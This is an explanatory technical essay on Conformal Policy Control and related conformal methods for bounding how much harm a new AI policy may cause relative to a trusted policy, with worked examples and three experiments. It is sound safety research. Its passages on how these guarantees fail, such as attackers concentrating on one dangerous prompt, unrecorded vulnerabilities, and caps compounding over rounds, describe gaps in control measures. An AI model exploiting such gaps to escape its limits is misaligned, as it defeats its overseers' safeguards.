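Developers who limit how far a policy may move from a trusted one usually have to choose the limit themselves. A quantilizer needs a fraction f and VALID needs an allowance per token, but people often have a clearer idea of how much harm they would accept. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) calculates the limit from that amount of harm. The user states a tolerated risk, α, and supplies a safe policy with records of its past responses and their outcomes. The method finds the largest limit that the records support, then enforces it by rejection sampling.

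Conformal policy control works for failures common enough to appear in the records, such as false medical claims. A few thousand records are too few to certify a risk as low as one in a billion.

### Calibrating on past cases

The method builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Its main assumption is that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Each case is therefore equally likely to come last.

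Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use this to choose a setting, such as the threshold of a filter. Each case has a loss of at most B, which depends on the setting. Given n past cases, they pick the least cautious setting at which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is there because the next case's loss is unknown, so the method assumes the largest possible loss, B. For example, if each error has a loss of 1 and the tolerated risk is 5%, a setting with four errors in 99 past cases barely passes, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%.

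To see why this works, we can imagine someone who knows all n + 1 losses and picks the least cautious setting at which their average is at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The real method replaces the unknown loss with B, so its setting is at least as cautious. If extra caution never increases the loss for any case, the expected loss under the real method is also at most α.

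Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on software that marks polyps in medical images, using 1,000 images for calibration and a tolerance of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed 9.87% of the polyp pixels on average.

### Clipping the new policy

Prinster and colleagues apply the same idea to a new policy π and a safe policy ρ. They limit the new policy's probability for each response to β times the safe policy's, then rescale:

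π_β(y) = min(π(y), β·ρ(y)) / ψ,

where ψ makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is small enough, this is simply the safe policy. As β grows, it approaches the new one.

Because of the rescaling, the ratio cap is β/ψ, which can be much larger than β. Suppose the safe policy produces a harmful response with probability 10⁻⁶, while the new policy produces it with probability 0.999 and divides the other 0.001 among the harmless responses in the same proportions as the safe policy. With β = 1, ψ is about 0.001, so the ratio cap is about 1,000 and the rescaled policy produces the harmful response with probability about 0.001.

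To sample from the clipped policy, the software draws a response y from π, keeps it with probability min(1, β·ρ(y)/π(y)), and otherwise draws again. This takes 1/ψ draws on average and doesn't require calculating ψ. When β is small, it can be quicker to draw from ρ and keep a response with probability min(1, π(y)/(β·ρ(y))).

The records come from the safe policy, so the developer estimates the clipped policy's risk by importance sampling, which weights each recorded loss by π_β(y)/ρ(y) and averages the results. The developer can do this without deploying the clipped policy.

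### Why the best-looking cap is a biased choice

A developer could estimate the risk at many values of β and pick the largest β whose estimate is at most α, but this favours estimates that are too low by chance, a bias known in decision theory as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten policies each have a true risk of 12%, and the developer tests each on 50 separate cases and accepts any with at most five failures. Each policy has a 44% chance of passing, so at least one almost always passes. Estimates for different values of β are computed from the same records, so they tend to be too high or too low together, which weakens the bias but does not remove it.

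Conformal risk control accounts for the selection only if more caution never increases a loss, and many losses do not meet this condition. For example, a filter might keep the claims in a medical answer whose confidence scores are above a threshold, with the loss equal to the share of kept claims that are false. If an answer has four claims and only the most confident one is false, a loose filter that keeps all four has a loss of 25%, while a strict filter that keeps only the most confident claim has a loss of 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses their method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose.

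The risk of a clipped policy can also rise and then fall as β increases. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and only A is harmful. The safe policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the new policy gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The risk is 10% under the safe policy, rises to 43% at β = 3, and falls to 30% at β = 6 because B's share of the probability grows.

The original method in effect starts from the most aggressive setting and stops at the first one that passes, so one estimate that is low by chance can make it accept a setting that is too risky. Prinster and colleagues start from the safe policy, increase β and stop before the first failure, so every smaller β has also passed. With exact risks and a tolerance of 35%, their search would stop at β = 1.17 in the three-response example. It would never reach β = 6, although that value also meets the tolerance.

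Changing the direction of the search does not by itself guarantee an expected loss of at most α. Prinster and colleagues construct three cases such that, whichever one comes last, the search picks a setting at which that case has the maximum loss. The expected loss is then 1.5 times α. This can happen because replacing a single record can change the chosen setting, so their guarantee includes a term for this sensitivity.

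### What the theorem guarantees

For losses between 0 and B, the main theorem states that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε limits the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another. For a yes-or-no harm with α = 5% and ε = 1%, the limit is 5.95%. The proof uses the fact that changing β by 1% changes the clipped policy's probability for any response by at most about 1%. This holds for any pair of policies, so the theorem needs no assumption about how smoothly harm varies with β. It does not supply a value for ε, however.

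The theorem also assumes that:

- the safe policy's true risk is at most α
- the safe, new and clipped policies can all produce the same responses
- some value of β passes the test
- prompts keep coming from the same distribution
- the weights on the records are exact

Computing exact weights is impractical when the records come from several rounds of different policies, because it requires summing over every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from samples. The theorem does not cover these approximations.

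The expected loss is an average over the calibration records and the new prompt and response, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for the original method. If half of all possible sets of records led to a risk of 9% and the other half to 1%, a guarantee of 5% would hold, but a developer with one set of records would not know which risk applied. Other methods guarantee that most calibrations are safe, but they usually have to be stricter.

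*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) independently derives a related guarantee based on stability. It covers settings that change the loss, such as a filter's threshold, but not changes of policy. For general losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee allows the expected loss to exceed α by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 5,000 cases and 101 candidate settings, this amount is about 3.5 percentage points.

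### A small calibration with invented data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded responses from the safe policy to one prompt, 15 of them harmful, and tolerates a risk of 5%. The figures are invented:

| Likelihood ratio, π(y)/ρ(y) | Records | Harmful records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 3 |
| 6 | 50 | 10 |

Assume that no possible response has a ratio above 6. Each record gets a weight equal to its ratio or β, whichever is smaller. The factor 1/ψ appears in every weight and cancels. The unknown next response gets the largest possible weight, β, and counts as harmful, so the corrected estimate is

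(weight of harmful records + β) / (weight of all records + β).

| β | Weight of harmful records | Weight of all records | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 27 | 800 | 3.6% |
| 3.3 | 40 | 865 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 47 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 67 | 1,000 | 7.3% |

The search stops at β = 3.3. Since ψ is about 0.865, the ratio cap is 3.8, and sampling takes about 1.2 draws from the new policy per response.

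The result depends on which responses were harmful. If the ten harmful records in the last group had been in the first group instead, the corrected estimate at β = 6 would be 1.8%, and the developer could use the new policy unchanged. A bound based only on the safe policy's overall rate of harm would be 6 × 1.5% = 9%, which would rule that out.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the new search on a filter for medical answers and did not change any policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The filter kept claims whose confidence scores passed a threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. Prinster and colleagues calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. They repeated this 25 times for tolerances from 0.5% to 10%.

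The average loss stayed at or below the target at every tolerance. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two other methods, and often many more. One, Learn Then Test, is stricter because it gives a high-probability guarantee. The other uses the original conformal method but replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. An answer whose most confident claim is false then has a loss of 100% at every threshold that keeps the claim. The new search in effect applies this replacement to the average loss instead of to each answer's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this gives a lower risk curve.

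The second experiment tested active learning, in which a model chooses which data to learn from, on datasets about robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The learner began with 48 records from a safe region and chose ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was least certain about. Prinster and colleagues artificially labelled some records infeasible, mostly unusual ones, which this kind of learner tends to choose. With a tolerance of 20%, their method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the prediction error fell, in some cases lower than without the limit. Infeasible records also had noisier measurements, so avoiding them may have directly lowered the error.

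In the third experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test that imitates protein design. Sequences containing certain patterns scored well, but some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The safe policy had learned from improvements found by a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects sequences. Preference training then improved the model over 20 rounds. Without a limit, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%.

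With tolerances above 60%, the limited policies did slightly better than the unlimited ones, probably because they wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. This is an advantage in a laboratory where each test costs money. But a tolerance of 60% allows failures to outnumber successes, so the result is not evidence that strict limits on dangerous behaviour would also improve performance.

A further test compared a standard optimiser with a version limited by the method on a two-dimensional problem. With the tolerance set at 40%, the limited version stayed well below it, while the standard optimiser exceeded it at all three temperatures tested. The limited version's rewards were similar or better.

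### Too few records for catastrophic harm

The correction for the next response limits how low a risk the method can certify. If none of the n records is harmful, the corrected estimate for a yes-or-no harm is β/(weight of all records + β). No record can weigh more than β, so the estimate is at least 1/(n + 1). With 5,000 harmless records, the estimate cannot fall below about 2×10⁻⁴. Certifying a risk of 10⁻⁹ requires at least 999,999,999 records, even if the clipped policy is identical to the safe one.

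Moving away from the safe policy requires more harmless records. With a ratio cap of M, the correction is about M/(n + M), so a cap of 10 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ require about ten billion of them. The sensitivity term would also have to be tiny, with ε around 10⁻⁹. When no β passes, the method returns the safe policy, and the assurance of safety is then only as strong as the user's reasons for trusting that policy.

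The correction gives some protection against harms too rare to appear in the records, because it limits the ratio cap, which applies to all harms, recorded or not. Since M/(n + M) cannot exceed α, the cap cannot be much above nα/(1 − α), or about 53 with 1,000 records and a tolerance of 5%. If a developer has other grounds for believing that the safe policy's risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹, they can then bound the clipped policy's risk at about 5×10⁻⁸.

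The calibration covers only recorded losses. A program with an unnoticed vulnerability has a recorded loss of zero, and the method may make such programs more likely, up to the ratio cap. This limit can loosen over repeated rounds, because Prinster and colleagues allow either the original safe policy or the previous round's clipped policy as the reference, and in the second case the caps multiply.

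### Average risk and changing prompts

A 1% tolerance allows one prompt in a hundred to produce harm every time, if the others never do. Prinster and colleagues consider an average guarantee appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular prompt. Guarantees for particular prompts need further assumptions or stricter limits.

The average also changes when people ask different questions. If the dangerous prompts grow from 1% to 5% of the total, the risk rises to 5% even though the policy is the same. An attacker who discovers a dangerous prompt can send only that prompt. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating, but new records take time to collect, and harm can occur in the meantime.

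### Limiting unnecessary interventions

Any limit on a policy can also spoil responses that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) bounds how often this happens. Its method uses a classifier to predict, after each possible next token, the probability that the base model would finish with a safe response. It removes tokens whose predicted probability is below a threshold c and rescales the rest.

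Suppose the base model responds safely to a prompt with probability p. If the predictions are exact, the share of its safe responses that the filter would interrupt is at most

[c/(1 − c)]·[(1 − p)/p].

With p = 0.9, this is 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the odds that a response will end unsafely as it gets longer. Among responses that end safely, these odds never rise on average, so they seldom become large. The cautious imitator's guarantee of keeping the true model depends on the same inequality.

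Real predictions contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c on safe responses from the base model. The original form of conformal risk control works here because raising c never reduces the number of interruptions. In tests on three datasets, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. These tests allowed up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, respectively, to be interrupted. The language model that judged the responses had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the classifier may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

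With exact predictions, the filtered model is never less safe on average than the base model, and it responds safely with probability at least c. But on a single prompt, that minimum improves on the base model only if c is above p, and the bound on interruptions already reaches 100% when c equals p. The theory therefore cannot guarantee both a safer response and a limited rate of unnecessary interruptions on the same prompt.
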